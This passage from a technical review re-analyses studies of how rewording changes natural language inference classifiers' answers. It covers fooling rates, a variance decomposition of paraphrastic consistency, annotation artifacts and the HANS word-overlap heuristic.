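Arakelyan and colleagues report two fooling rates. The relaxed rate counts any change of label:

relaxed fooling rate = (correctly answered pairs for which at least one of the ten rewordings changes the label) / (all correctly answered pairs)

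The strict rate counts only reversals between entailment and contradiction, except for neutral pairs, where any change counts because neutral has no opposite. The table shows averages over the six classifiers, in per cent. SNLI is an older dataset with the same three labels, and Adversarial NLI came out in three rounds.

| Test set | Accuracy on the original pairs | Relaxed fooling rate | Strict fooling rate |
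|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.9 | 12.9 | 6.6 |
| SNLI | 86.7 | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 45.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 31.6 | 48.5 | 31.3 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 33.0 | 48.2 | 27.0 |

The researchers give an average relaxed rate of 23.7% for the four test sets other than MNLI. They weighted each set by its full size, but the test included only pairs the classifiers had answered correctly, which excluded most of the adversarial pairs. Weighting by the number of correctly answered pairs instead gives about 20%.

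The adversarial rows are weak evidence about the effect of wording. With three labels to choose from, a classifier that is right on a third of the pairs may be guessing, and guesses change easily. The researchers suspect that many of the answers that changed had been correct only by luck. The 16.5% for SNLI is a better guide to how these classifiers behave on unfamiliar data.

True reversals affected only about 2% of the MNLI pairs, and most label changes were to or from "neutral". The researchers write that more than half of the changes were reversals, because the strict rate of 6.6% is just over half the overall rate of 12.9%. But the strict rate counts every change on a neutral pair. It was 14.3% for neutral pairs, compared with 2.8% for entailment pairs and 3.7% for contradictions, so neutral pairs supply about two thirds of the strict total.

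Many of the changed answers also seem to have been low-confidence predictions. When a rewording changed the label, the classifier's probabilities were spread more evenly over the three labels than for the original pair. Rewordings that changed the answer were about as similar to the original sentence, on a standard numerical measure, as those that didn't.

### What a rate of 12.9% means

The 12.9% is the share of pairs for which at least one of ten rewordings changes the answer. The paper's abstract calls it a performance degradation, which is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy of 12.9 percentage points.

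At the average failure rate, 129 of every 1,000 correctly answered MNLI pairs fail, meaning that at least one of a pair's ten rewordings changes the model's answer. If only one rewording changes the answer in each failing pair, 129 of the 10,000 answers change, or 1.3%. If all ten do, 1,290 change, or 12.9%. The average rate of change per rewording must be between these two figures.

The lower end is plausible. If every rewording had an independent 1.4% chance of changing the answer, ten attempts would produce a fooling rate of 12.9%. But some pairs are surely more fragile than others, so the average chance per rewording would have to be above 1.4% to produce the same rate.

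Using ten rewordings per hypothesis also raises the chance that at least one is faulty. To check the rewordings, two people compared 100 original hypotheses with reworded versions and judged 99% of them equivalent. If 1% of rewordings alter the meaning, and the bad ones are spread at random, then 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%, of hypotheses have at least one bad rewording among their ten. Many bad rewordings would not change the correct label, and a sample of 100 is too small to estimate the 1% precisely. Still, some of the 12.9% may be cases in which the classifier labelled the new pair correctly, and its mistake was to treat the two hypotheses as equivalent in step 3.

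### A single rewording, checked by people

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, used one rewording per example and checked it more strictly. They started with 2,400 test pairs from the first three Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, which label each pair either entailed or not entailed. A language model wrote three rewordings of each premise and each hypothesis, 14,400 in all. The researchers discarded those too close to the original, which left 2,449.

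Crowd workers marked whether each remaining sentence was grammatical and rated from 0 to 100 how well it kept the original meaning. The researchers kept 1,350 of the sentences and rejected the other 45%. Machine rewordings evidently need checking, and *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) relies partly on paraphrases that crowd workers wrote. Finally, Verma and colleagues checked their examples by hand and dropped another 52, about 4%, because the rewording might have changed the correct label. Of the 1,126 that remained, 602 had a new hypothesis, 402 a new premise and 122 both.

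They tested large versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, an older type of network called a BiLSTM, and GPT-3, which they prompted without fine-tuning. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, reworded pairs | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

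Rewording barely changed accuracy, and BERT's even rose slightly, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out. RoBERTa was right on 944 of the original pairs and wrong on 182. Rewording changed 5.5% of its right answers, about 52 pairs, and 20.9% of its wrong ones, about 38 pairs. In total, about 90 answers changed, but the number of right answers fell by only about 14. Comparing only accuracy before and after rewording would therefore miss most of the inconsistency.

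Wrong answers were almost four times as likely to change as right ones. Arakelyan and colleagues left out all pairs that a classifier first got wrong, so the figure comparable to theirs is 5.5%, not 8.0%. The large RoBERTa had a relaxed fooling rate of 11.6% on MNLI, about twice the 5.5%.

The number of attempts could explain this gap by itself. A fooling rate of 11.6% over ten rewordings means that between 1.2% and 11.6% of individual rewordings change the answer, a range that includes 5.5%. The number of labels also matters, because with two labels a change from contradiction to neutral doesn't count. On MNLI, most of the fooled contradiction pairs never produced a full reversal.

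In other respects, Verma and colleagues' test should have been harder. They threw out near-copies, kept rewordings whether or not the classifier recognised them as equivalent, and used a dataset that the classifiers had not seen in training. They also sometimes reworded both sentences, and in those cases the transformer models changed 12 to 14% of their answers. Yet their test produced the smaller number, so the fooling rates probably look so high mainly because a pair counts as failed after a single miss in ten.

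Replacing single words produces similar results. Zgreabăn and colleagues replaced a word that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis, and models that labelled the original problem correctly also labelled 97% of its variants correctly.

### Do larger models change their answers less often?

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, compared a smaller and a larger version of seven pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on SNLI and on RTE data, so the test sentences came from the same source as the training data. They used QuillBot, an online paraphrasing tool, to reword each hypothesis once, and kept a rewording if three crowd workers rated its similarity to the original at least 4 out of 5 on average. This left 4,406 pairs for SNLI and 248 for RTE. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the answer changed, whether or not the original answer was right.

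| Model | SNLI, smaller | SNLI, larger | RTE, smaller | RTE, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.0 | 9.9 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| RoBERTa | 9.6 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| Electra | 9.2 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 16.3 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 13.9 |
| BART | 10.8 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| T5 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 8.6 |

Similarity ratings are a fairly weak check on whether rewording a sentence preserved its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed, and recommends asking them directly whether the meaning is the same. Some of the changed answers in the table may therefore be correct.

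In Jang and colleagues' benchmark, the larger version of a model did better on reworded NLI problems in all fourteen comparisons. The gains are modest, mostly between one and two points on SNLI. On RTE, a three-point gain amounts to only seven or eight pairs. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more consistent, which is fair for the benchmark as a whole. It covers seven datasets and several kinds of consistency, and many differences between the two sizes were not statistically significant.

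Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy. Larger models make fewer mistakes, and wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Arakelyan and colleagues' results for three sizes of DeBERTa fit this explanation. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 88.8% for the smallest version to 91.3% for the middle one and 91.4% for the largest, while the fooling rate fell from 13.8% to 11.5% and then levelled off. On SNLI, the middle version was both the most accurate and the least often fooled.

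DistilBART, which imitates BART, is an exception. Its fooling rate was 16.8% on MNLI and 23.7% on SNLI, compared with 12.4% and 15.5% for BART. It was also about three points less accurate on both, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the smallest DeBERTa had the same 84.4% accuracy on SNLI and a fooling rate of only 17.0%. Imitating a larger model's outputs may preserve its accuracy better than its consistency, though one distilled model is weak evidence for a general rule.

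Much bigger models aren't necessarily more consistent either. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) fine-tuned newer language models on SNLI and tested them on the BECEL rewordings. LLaMA-7B, with 7 billion parameters, changed its answer on 15.7% of them, about twice as often as the large RoBERTa had. Flan-T5-XL changed its answer on 8.7%, compared with 17.0% for a T5 of the same size without the instruction training. So a model's training before fine-tuning can matter more than its size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, among prompted models, accuracy and consistency under rewording rose together only above about 15 billion parameters.

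Training on altered sentences helped little. Jang and colleagues gave the smaller RoBERTa additional examples in which a program had swapped words for similar ones. On RTE, the model's rate of changed answers fell from 12.8% to between 11.3% and 11.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. About 45% of the inconsistent answers involved a change in sentence structure, such as from active to passive, which swapping words can't produce.

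A low rate of changed answers is a good sign only if the classifier does change its answer when the meaning changes. Jang and colleagues reversed the meaning of hypotheses that followed from their premises, for example by inserting "not". On RTE, the smaller RoBERTa kept its original answer 56.9% of the time and the larger one 24.6%. On SNLI the rates were lower, at 9.5% and 5.9%, but the researchers attribute this mainly to an imbalance in the training data, where almost 68% of the pairs with a negated hypothesis are contradictions.

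## How much of a model's error is due to wording?

When RoBERTa-large chooses between two explanations of a short story, wording accounts for about 45% of the variation in whether it answers correctly. The rest comes from differences between the problems. This estimate combines results from Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger's *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* with a new measure of consistency, which, unlike a fooling rate, hardly depends on how many rewordings a tester tries.

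### The chance that two wordings get the same result

Srikanth and colleagues call a set of paraphrases of one problem a bucket. All paraphrases in a bucket have the same correct label. Let θ be a model's accuracy within a bucket, so θ = 0.8 if the model is right on four out of five paraphrases.

Now pick two paraphrases from the bucket at random. The model is right on both with probability θ² and wrong on both with probability (1 − θ)². Paraphrastic consistency, or P_C, is the sum of these two probabilities, averaged over all buckets. With E standing for the average:

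P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

The only other possibility is that the model gets one paraphrase right and the other wrong. This can happen in two orders, each with probability θ(1 − θ), so the same quantity is also

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

For a bucket with θ = 0.8, the first formula gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the second gives 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68.

The researchers used tasks with only two possible answers, so a model that is wrong on both paraphrases has given the same answer twice. With three possible answers, a model could give two different wrong answers and still count as consistent.

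The formula also allows the same paraphrase to come up twice, which always counts as a match. In a bucket of eight, this understates the disagreement between different paraphrases by one eighth.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's overall accuracy is A, the variance of these scores is A(1 − A), which is 0.16 for a model that is 80% accurate. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, splits this into two parts:

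A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first part is the average variance within buckets, where only the wording changes. The second is the variance between buckets, which is large if the model finds some problems much harder than others. The wording part also appears in the formula for P_C, so it equals (1 − P_C)/2. Dividing it by the total gives

share of variance due to wording = (1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A))

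All three imaginary models below are 80% accurate.

| Pattern of right answers | P_C | Variance within buckets | Variance between buckets | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every paraphrase of 80% of the problems, and none of the rest | 1.00 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 80% of the paraphrases of every problem | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0 | 100% |
| Every paraphrase of 70% of the problems, half the paraphrases of another 20%, and none of the last 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 31% |

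The second model has the lowest P_C possible at its accuracy. The variance between buckets can't be negative, so P_C can't fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A). This lower bound is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. A P_C of 0.91 would therefore be close to the lowest possible for a model with 95% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the same P_C would mean that wording accounted for only 19% of the variance.

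The share of variance due to wording can differ from the share of errors that depend on wording. The third model in the table is wrong on 20% of all paraphrases, and half of those errors are on problems that it gets right in some other wording. But only 31% of its variance is due to wording.

When a model gets one paraphrase wrong, the chance that it gets another from the same bucket right is (1 − P_C) / (2(1 − A)). This is 0% for the first model, 80% for the second and 25% for the third. The second model's chance equals its overall accuracy because an error on one paraphrase doesn't affect its chance of getting another right.

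### Two kinds of everyday inference

Srikanth and colleagues measured P_C on two variants of NLI that rely heavily on everyday knowledge.

In defeasible NLI, the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and the model has to predict whether a third sentence, called the update, makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the premise might be that a woman is throwing a bowling ball down an alley, and the hypothesis that she is getting a strike. An update that the ball first falls in the gutter makes the hypothesis less likely.

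The defeasible problems come from image captions, descriptions of everyday events, and statements about social norms. The problems about norms have no premise. In one of them, the update "You are too lazy to get out of bed" weakens the hypothesis that it is okay to cancel a job interview.

In abductive NLI, the model reads two observations and chooses the more plausible explanation of what happened in between. In one problem, George decides to buy a TV, and later things turn out just as he had hoped. The two explanations are that the TV had a cracked screen, or that George took it home, unpacked it and put it where he wanted it. The second is clearly better.

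### How the researchers collected the paraphrases

The researchers took 250 abductive problems and 250 defeasible problems from each of the three sources. An automatic filter had rated half of each group easy and half difficult. For each problem, three crowd workers each wrote three paraphrases while a display showed them how much their wording overlapped with the original.

The workers reworded only the update or, in abductive problems, the two explanations. The rest of the problem stayed the same. A paraphrase had to keep the correct label, avoid contradicting the rest of the problem, and fit the same situation. It did not have to mean exactly the same as the original, as these examples show:

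| Original | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| George unpacks the TV and puts it where he wants it. | George brought the new TV home and mounted it on the wall. | He returned the TV. |
| Both men are adjusting their wheels as they walk. | As they stride along, both men are changing the settings on their wheels. | While walking the men re-wax their boards. |
| You are too lazy to get out of bed. | You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed. | You're feeling sick and can't make yourself rise from bed. |

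The last rejected sentence would reverse the correct label, because illness is a good reason to cancel an interview.

One of the researchers checked every paraphrase. A second researcher and two outside annotators also judged a sample of 100, and agreement among the four was 0.81 (Fleiss' kappa). The researchers tried checking equivalence automatically with an NLI model, but found it too strict for the kind of paraphrase they wanted. The final dataset, ParaNLU, has 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 problems, about eight per problem.

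The researchers spread the sample evenly across levels of RoBERTa's confidence in the correct answer, so it includes many problems that RoBERTa found difficult. RoBERTa was right on only 51% to 54% of the original problems in the sample, compared with 83% to 91% of the full test sets. The researchers therefore also report corrected figures, which weight the problems to match the distribution of confidence levels in a full test set.

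### Results by model

The table gives corrected accuracy on the paraphrases and then corrected P_C, both as percentages. The bag-of-words model uses only the words and short phrases in the text. The researchers prompted GPT-3 Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, with 36 examples and trained the other models on each task.

| Model | Abductive | Defeasible, captions | Defeasible, events | Defeasible, norms |
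|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.4 / 100 | 52.6 / 80.9 | 53.2 / 76.5 | 54.9 / 78.5 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 / 100 | 60.4 / 74.2 | 61.1 / 74.8 | 59.7 / 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | 81.5 / 86.3 | 84.6 / 90.1 | 77.9 / 87.1 | 87.8 / 91.9 |
| DeBERTa | 77.3 / 79.7 | 80.5 / 84.1 | 81.8 / 87.3 | 78.6 / 83.7 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.4 / 79.1 | 51.3 / 88.0 | 50.6 / 89.6 | 53.0 / 90.9 |

For RoBERTa on abductive problems, the total variance is 0.815 × 0.185 = 0.151. The part due to wording is (1 − 0.863)/2 = 0.0685, which is about 45% of the total. Counting only pairs of different paraphrases would raise that share to about half.

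By the same figures, if RoBERTa gets one paraphrase of an abductive problem wrong, it has a 37% chance of getting another right. If it gets the first one right, it has only an 8% chance of getting the other wrong. In Verma and colleagues' single rewordings, wrong answers also changed far more often than right ones.

Wording accounts for 37% to 38% of RoBERTa's variance on the three defeasible sets. These estimates depend a good deal on the correction. Without it, RoBERTa has an accuracy of 56.4% and a P_C of 69.8% on the abductive paraphrases, which would put the share of variance due to wording at 61%.

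DeBERTa's share is higher, between 43% and 58%. DeBERTa was also less accurate than RoBERTa on the paraphrases in three of the four sets, even though it was more accurate on all four full test sets. The sampling may be partly responsible, because the researchers chose the problems by RoBERTa's confidence, and reweighting may not fully undo the effect of that choice on DeBERTa.

Training one RoBERTa model on all three defeasible sources together didn't make it more consistent. Its P_C was between 86.8% and 88.6%, and on each source it was slightly lower than that of the separately trained classifier.

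### Perfect consistency at chance level

The bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM both had a P_C of 100% on abductive problems, with accuracies of 52.4% and 51.6%. A model would produce this result if it always chose the first explanation, much as the imaginary Model X always answered "contradiction", because every θ would then be 1 or 0.

The published figures don't show which answers these two models gave, but their corrected accuracy on the paraphrases exactly matches their accuracy on the full test set, as one would expect if their answers never varied.

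GPT-3 Curie's high P_C on defeasible problems probably has a similar explanation. Srikanth and colleagues call its consistency competitive with RoBERTa's, but Curie's accuracy was only 51% to 53%. Wording accounts for 18% to 24% of its variance, about half of RoBERTa's share. If Curie mostly repeated one label, the remaining variance mainly reflects which problems had that label as the correct answer.

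### Why the average score can stay stable

Gains and losses can largely cancel out in the average, as they did in Verma and colleagues' test, so a share of 45% doesn't mean that nearly half of a benchmark score is noise.

The share of a model's error attributed to wording depends on which variance is being split, as two recent analyses of language models show. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation due to task difficulty from variation due to prompt formulation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that changes that preserve meaning account for nearly half of the variance in performance in *Brittlebench*.

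Messing's analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, attributed only 2.7% of the variance in the average score to prompts and about 80% to the choice of questions. The prompts differed only in the instructions around the questions, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four versions. The 2.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often rewording a question would change the answer.

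### Human and machine paraphrases

Srikanth and colleagues also collected 7,295 paraphrases of the same 1,000 problems from a specialised paraphrasing model and a version of GPT-3, and one of the researchers again checked the results. They gave the two models only the sentence to reword, whereas the crowd workers had seen the whole problem.

RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine paraphrases than on the human ones in three of the four sets. The exception was the set about social norms. The researchers suggest that people had less context when rewording sentences from these problems, which have no premise.

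The crowd workers changed both vocabulary and grammar more than the machines did. On a scale where 0 means identical words, the human paraphrases averaged 34 to 40 across the four sets, and the machine paraphrases averaged 24 to 31. Studies that use only machine paraphrases may therefore underestimate how inconsistent a classifier is on sentences that people write. But the human paraphrases were also further from the originals in meaning, so some of the extra inconsistency may be due to new content rather than new wording.

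### Accidental clues to the label

Crowd workers wrote the original updates, so the updates could contain accidental clues to the label, like the negations in MNLI. If a paraphrase removed a clue that RoBERTa relied on, its answer might change.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained a second RoBERTa on the updates alone, without the premise or hypothesis. If this classifier got the original problem right, they counted it as likely to contain a clue. They then calculated the ordinary RoBERTa's corrected P_C for each group:

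| Defeasible problems | Clue likely | Clue unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 91.4 | 84.0 |
| Events | 87.4 | 86.5 |
| Norms | 90.9 | 93.5 |

Accidental clues can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa was also inconsistent on problems that probably had none. On the captions, it was even less consistent on those problems.

The researchers also conclude that rewording removed most of the clues. They base this on the update-only classifier's corrected accuracy, which was 54% to 59% on paraphrases where a clue was likely. Its uncorrected accuracy was 77% to 82%, which suggests that many clues remained.

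### Pretraining and fine-tuning

To find out how pretraining affects consistency, Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion tokens. They fine-tuned all of them on the same data. Accuracy and P_C both rose with every increase in pretraining data.

The share of variance due to wording also fell steeply up to 100 million pretraining tokens, then stayed nearly constant. More pretraining still raised P_C, but by about as much as one would expect from the higher accuracy alone.

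Fine-tuning seemed to have the opposite effect. The researchers fine-tuned the large RoBERTa on 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or all of each defeasible source's training examples, which numbered between 28,300 and 75,200 per source. P_C fell as the number of examples grew.

Classifiers fine-tuned on 5% of the examples or fewer gave the same answer to every problem, so their P_C was very high and their accuracy was about 50%. Consistency can only fall from that level once a classifier starts giving different answers to different problems, so the drop does not show that fine-tuning makes a model worse at handling paraphrases. A fairer test would compare classifiers that had all learned the task.

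### Are wording errors language errors?

Srikanth and colleagues compare their inference problems to arithmetic word problems. A child who gets one wrong may have misunderstood the text or added incorrectly. The researchers assume that knowledge of language can be separated from knowledge of the world, and they vary the wording to isolate knowledge of language. They conclude that a model's inconsistent handling of language will distort measurements of its reasoning.

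But some of the paraphrases change more than the wording. Recognizing that "mounted it on the wall" fits a purchase that turned out well requires knowing that people often hang TVs on walls. In another problem, the researchers accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount." A model that fails on the new version may lack knowledge of what a coupon does. The researchers acknowledge that some of the human paraphrases involve reasoning that falls between linguistic and world knowledge.

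Added details are unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, because it also occurs with stricter paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on reworded questions that had to ask for exactly the same information. They kept a paraphrase only if a language model judged it equivalent and an NLI classifier found entailment in both directions. GPT-4.1 still gave conflicting answers to different wordings of 15% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark.

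Faghih and colleagues then required a second, stronger language model to also classify the paraphrases as equivalent. This raised the filter's agreement with human judges from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They measured how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across the paraphrases. With the stricter filter, this rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, so faulty paraphrases may have caused about a third of the mismatches found with the earlier filter. For Qwen-3 0.6B, a much smaller model, the rate rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%.

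Even if a model's answers change between perfect paraphrases, its errors may not come from poor understanding of language. Suppose that a model answers correctly whenever its score for the right answer is above 0, and that each wording moves the score up or down by 1. The answer will depend on the wording if a problem's average score is 0.5, but not if it is 3. Better reasoning could raise the average from 0.5 to 3 and make the model consistent without changing how it handles language.

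ParaNLU's results fit this possibility. In the sample spread evenly across confidence levels, RoBERTa's P_C was 70% to 76%. When the sample was reweighted to match ordinary test sets, where RoBERTa usually assigned high confidence to the right answer, P_C was 86% to 92%.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The paraphrases left the premise and hypothesis unchanged, so a model that misread the premise could get every paraphrase in the bucket wrong. The variance split would count this as a difference between problems, even though the model had misunderstood a sentence.

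Being right on every paraphrase of a problem also doesn't show that a model can use the underlying fact in other problems. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) applied the formula for P_C to groups of defeasible problems that depend on the same fact but describe different situations. In two of the problems, the model has to judge whether some people are tall. One update says that their long legs step across several logs at once, and the other says that they can easily touch the top of a train. All the models got the train problem right, but several got the log problem wrong.

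The last column below applies the earlier formula for the share of variance within buckets to these groups. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency on problems about the same fact | Share of variance within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 82.6 | 79 |
| DeBERTa | 91.1 | 87.0 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 92.6 | 88.7 | 82 |

For RoBERTa on paraphrases of caption problems, the share within buckets was only 38%. If RoBERTa gets one paraphrase right, it will probably get the next one right, but success on one problem about a fact is a much weaker predictor of success on another problem about the same fact. There were only about five problems per fact on average, and groups that small make a model look more consistent than it is. The errors of all three models may therefore be spread almost at random across the facts.

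## Why does wording change the answer?

A classifier can get most of MNLI right without doing the reasoning the pairs seem to call for, and this is the best-supported explanation of why its answers depend on wording. Certain words in the hypothesis predict the label, as does the number of words the two sentences share. Where the training data don't determine how to treat a construction, chance events during training can. Faulty tests and disputed labels also make models appear inconsistent. They explain few of the failures on templates, but it is uncertain how many of the changed answers on ordinary text they explain.

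### Words that predict the label

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained such a program, which looked only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network. These are the accuracies in per cent:

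| What the program does | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Reads the hypothesis (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Reads the hypothesis (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 |

The clues in the wording come from the habits of crowd workers who had to write many hypotheses quickly. They often negated a premise to contradict it, added a reason or purpose to write something that might be true, and replaced a specific word with a general one to write something that was certainly true. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged these habits. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment in the dataset. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts.

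Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full classifiers gain from these clues by splitting the test pairs into those that their hypothesis-only program got right and those it got wrong. The best of three networks scored 87.6% on the first group in MNLI and 64.1% on the second. The clues evidently help a lot, but the network also used other information, since the clues point to a wrong label on the second group and would have led to a score close to 0% there on their own.

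All of these were older networks, but transformers can use the same clues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that RoBERTa also does well on SNLI and MNLI when given only the hypothesis.

A model that relies on such clues will be sensitive to wording. "You have never outwitted me" contains "never", a typical sign of contradiction, whereas "All your attempts to outwit me have failed" has no such sign. RoBERTa's answers to the "respectively" templates fit this explanation, since they seemed to depend on the word "not". However, Srikanth and colleagues found that RoBERTa was also inconsistent on problems that probably contained no such clue.

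Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of "not" directly in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Six older networks lost 23 percentage points of accuracy on average. They answered "neutral" more often, whereas they should have made more false "contradiction" errors if they had simply taken "not" as a sign of contradiction.

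Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered the same networks' scores by 17 points on average. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from adding words that the premise lacks, and comparatively little from "not". The addition hardly affected people's labels, which still matched the official ones on 91% of a sample.

### Changing a single word

A model can also learn which label goes with a particular pair of words. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". In SNLI, both sentences are assumed to describe the same event, so the second contradicts the first.

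People find the resulting 8,193 pairs easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. Three neural networks trained on SNLI still scored 22 to 33 points lower on them than on the SNLI test set. The best of the three, ESIM, scored 96.1% when the replaced word was a colour, 25.4% when it was a country and 3.3% when it was a planet, although each case requires recognising that two things of the same kind are different.

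ESIM had seen all of these words in training. Its accuracy depended on how often it had seen the same two words in a contradiction, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis:

| Contradictions in the training data with this word pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1–4 | 70.6 |
| 5–9 | 91.4 |
| 10–49 | 92.1 |
| 50–99 | 97.5 |
| 100 or more | 98.5 |

ESIM apparently learned many separate word pairs and only a weak general rule. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, scored 85.8% on the whole test.

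BERT has much more knowledge of words from pretraining, yet its accuracy on the "but not" template of Tarunesh and colleagues still varied widely from one profession to another. This could be because some professions appeared more often than others in its training data, but the template results alone can't confirm it.

Relying on familiar examples can also make a model keep its answer when a change in wording should alter it. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, took SNLI training pairs in which one sentence had a general word and the other a more specific one, such as "bridge" and "footbridge", and swapped the two words. A premise about children on a footbridge entails that they are on a bridge, but after the swap the correct label is neutral. ESIM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 64.8%, and was only 31.5% on the pairs for which the swap changed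 the correct label. The researchers attribute this partly to ESIM's tendency to repeat its answer to the original pair, which the new one closely resembles.

### Counting shared words instead of reasoning

A hypothesis that contains only words from the premise usually follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers use this regularity as a shortcut and built a test for it, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the examples and the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer because the difference between them was often unclear in these sentences.

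The test covers three versions of the shortcut. The last two columns give the accuracy of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, in per cent.

| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Example where this is wrong | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
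| a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

In each row, BERT's two accuracies add up to between 103% and 114%, so it barely distinguished true hypotheses from false ones.

MNLI contains few examples that would teach a classifier not to rely on the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in every 3,000 training examples, to show that word order matters.

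The researchers think BERT was probably capable of learning the distinction. Earlier tests had shown that pretrained BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT probably had the knowledge, but training on MNLI didn't teach it how to use that knowledge for inference.

The overlap shortcut can account for two seemingly opposite kinds of error. Rearranging the words of a premise keeps overlap high, and the model wrongly answers "entailment". If a true hypothesis is reworded, overlap falls and the model may wrongly answer "neutral". This would fit Arakelyan and colleagues' finding that most label changes caused by rewording were to or from "neutral".

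But BERT did not follow the shortcut everywhere. It rejected 50% of the false hypotheses about clauses after words such as "if" and "unless", and 39% of those based on misreading a sentence with "and", but none of those that swapped subject and object. It also got most of Tarunesh and colleagues' name swaps with "taller than" right, although the two sentences in each pair contain exactly the same words. BERT seems to use the shortcut by default but not for some constructions, and chance may partly determine which ones.

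### A hundred copies of one classifier

The best evidence for the role of chance comes from McCoy and colleagues, who fine-tuned a hundred copies of BERT on MNLI with only random differences in training. The copies scored almost the same on MNLI but differed greatly on HANS. The table gives percentages for five constructions in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

| Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
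|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
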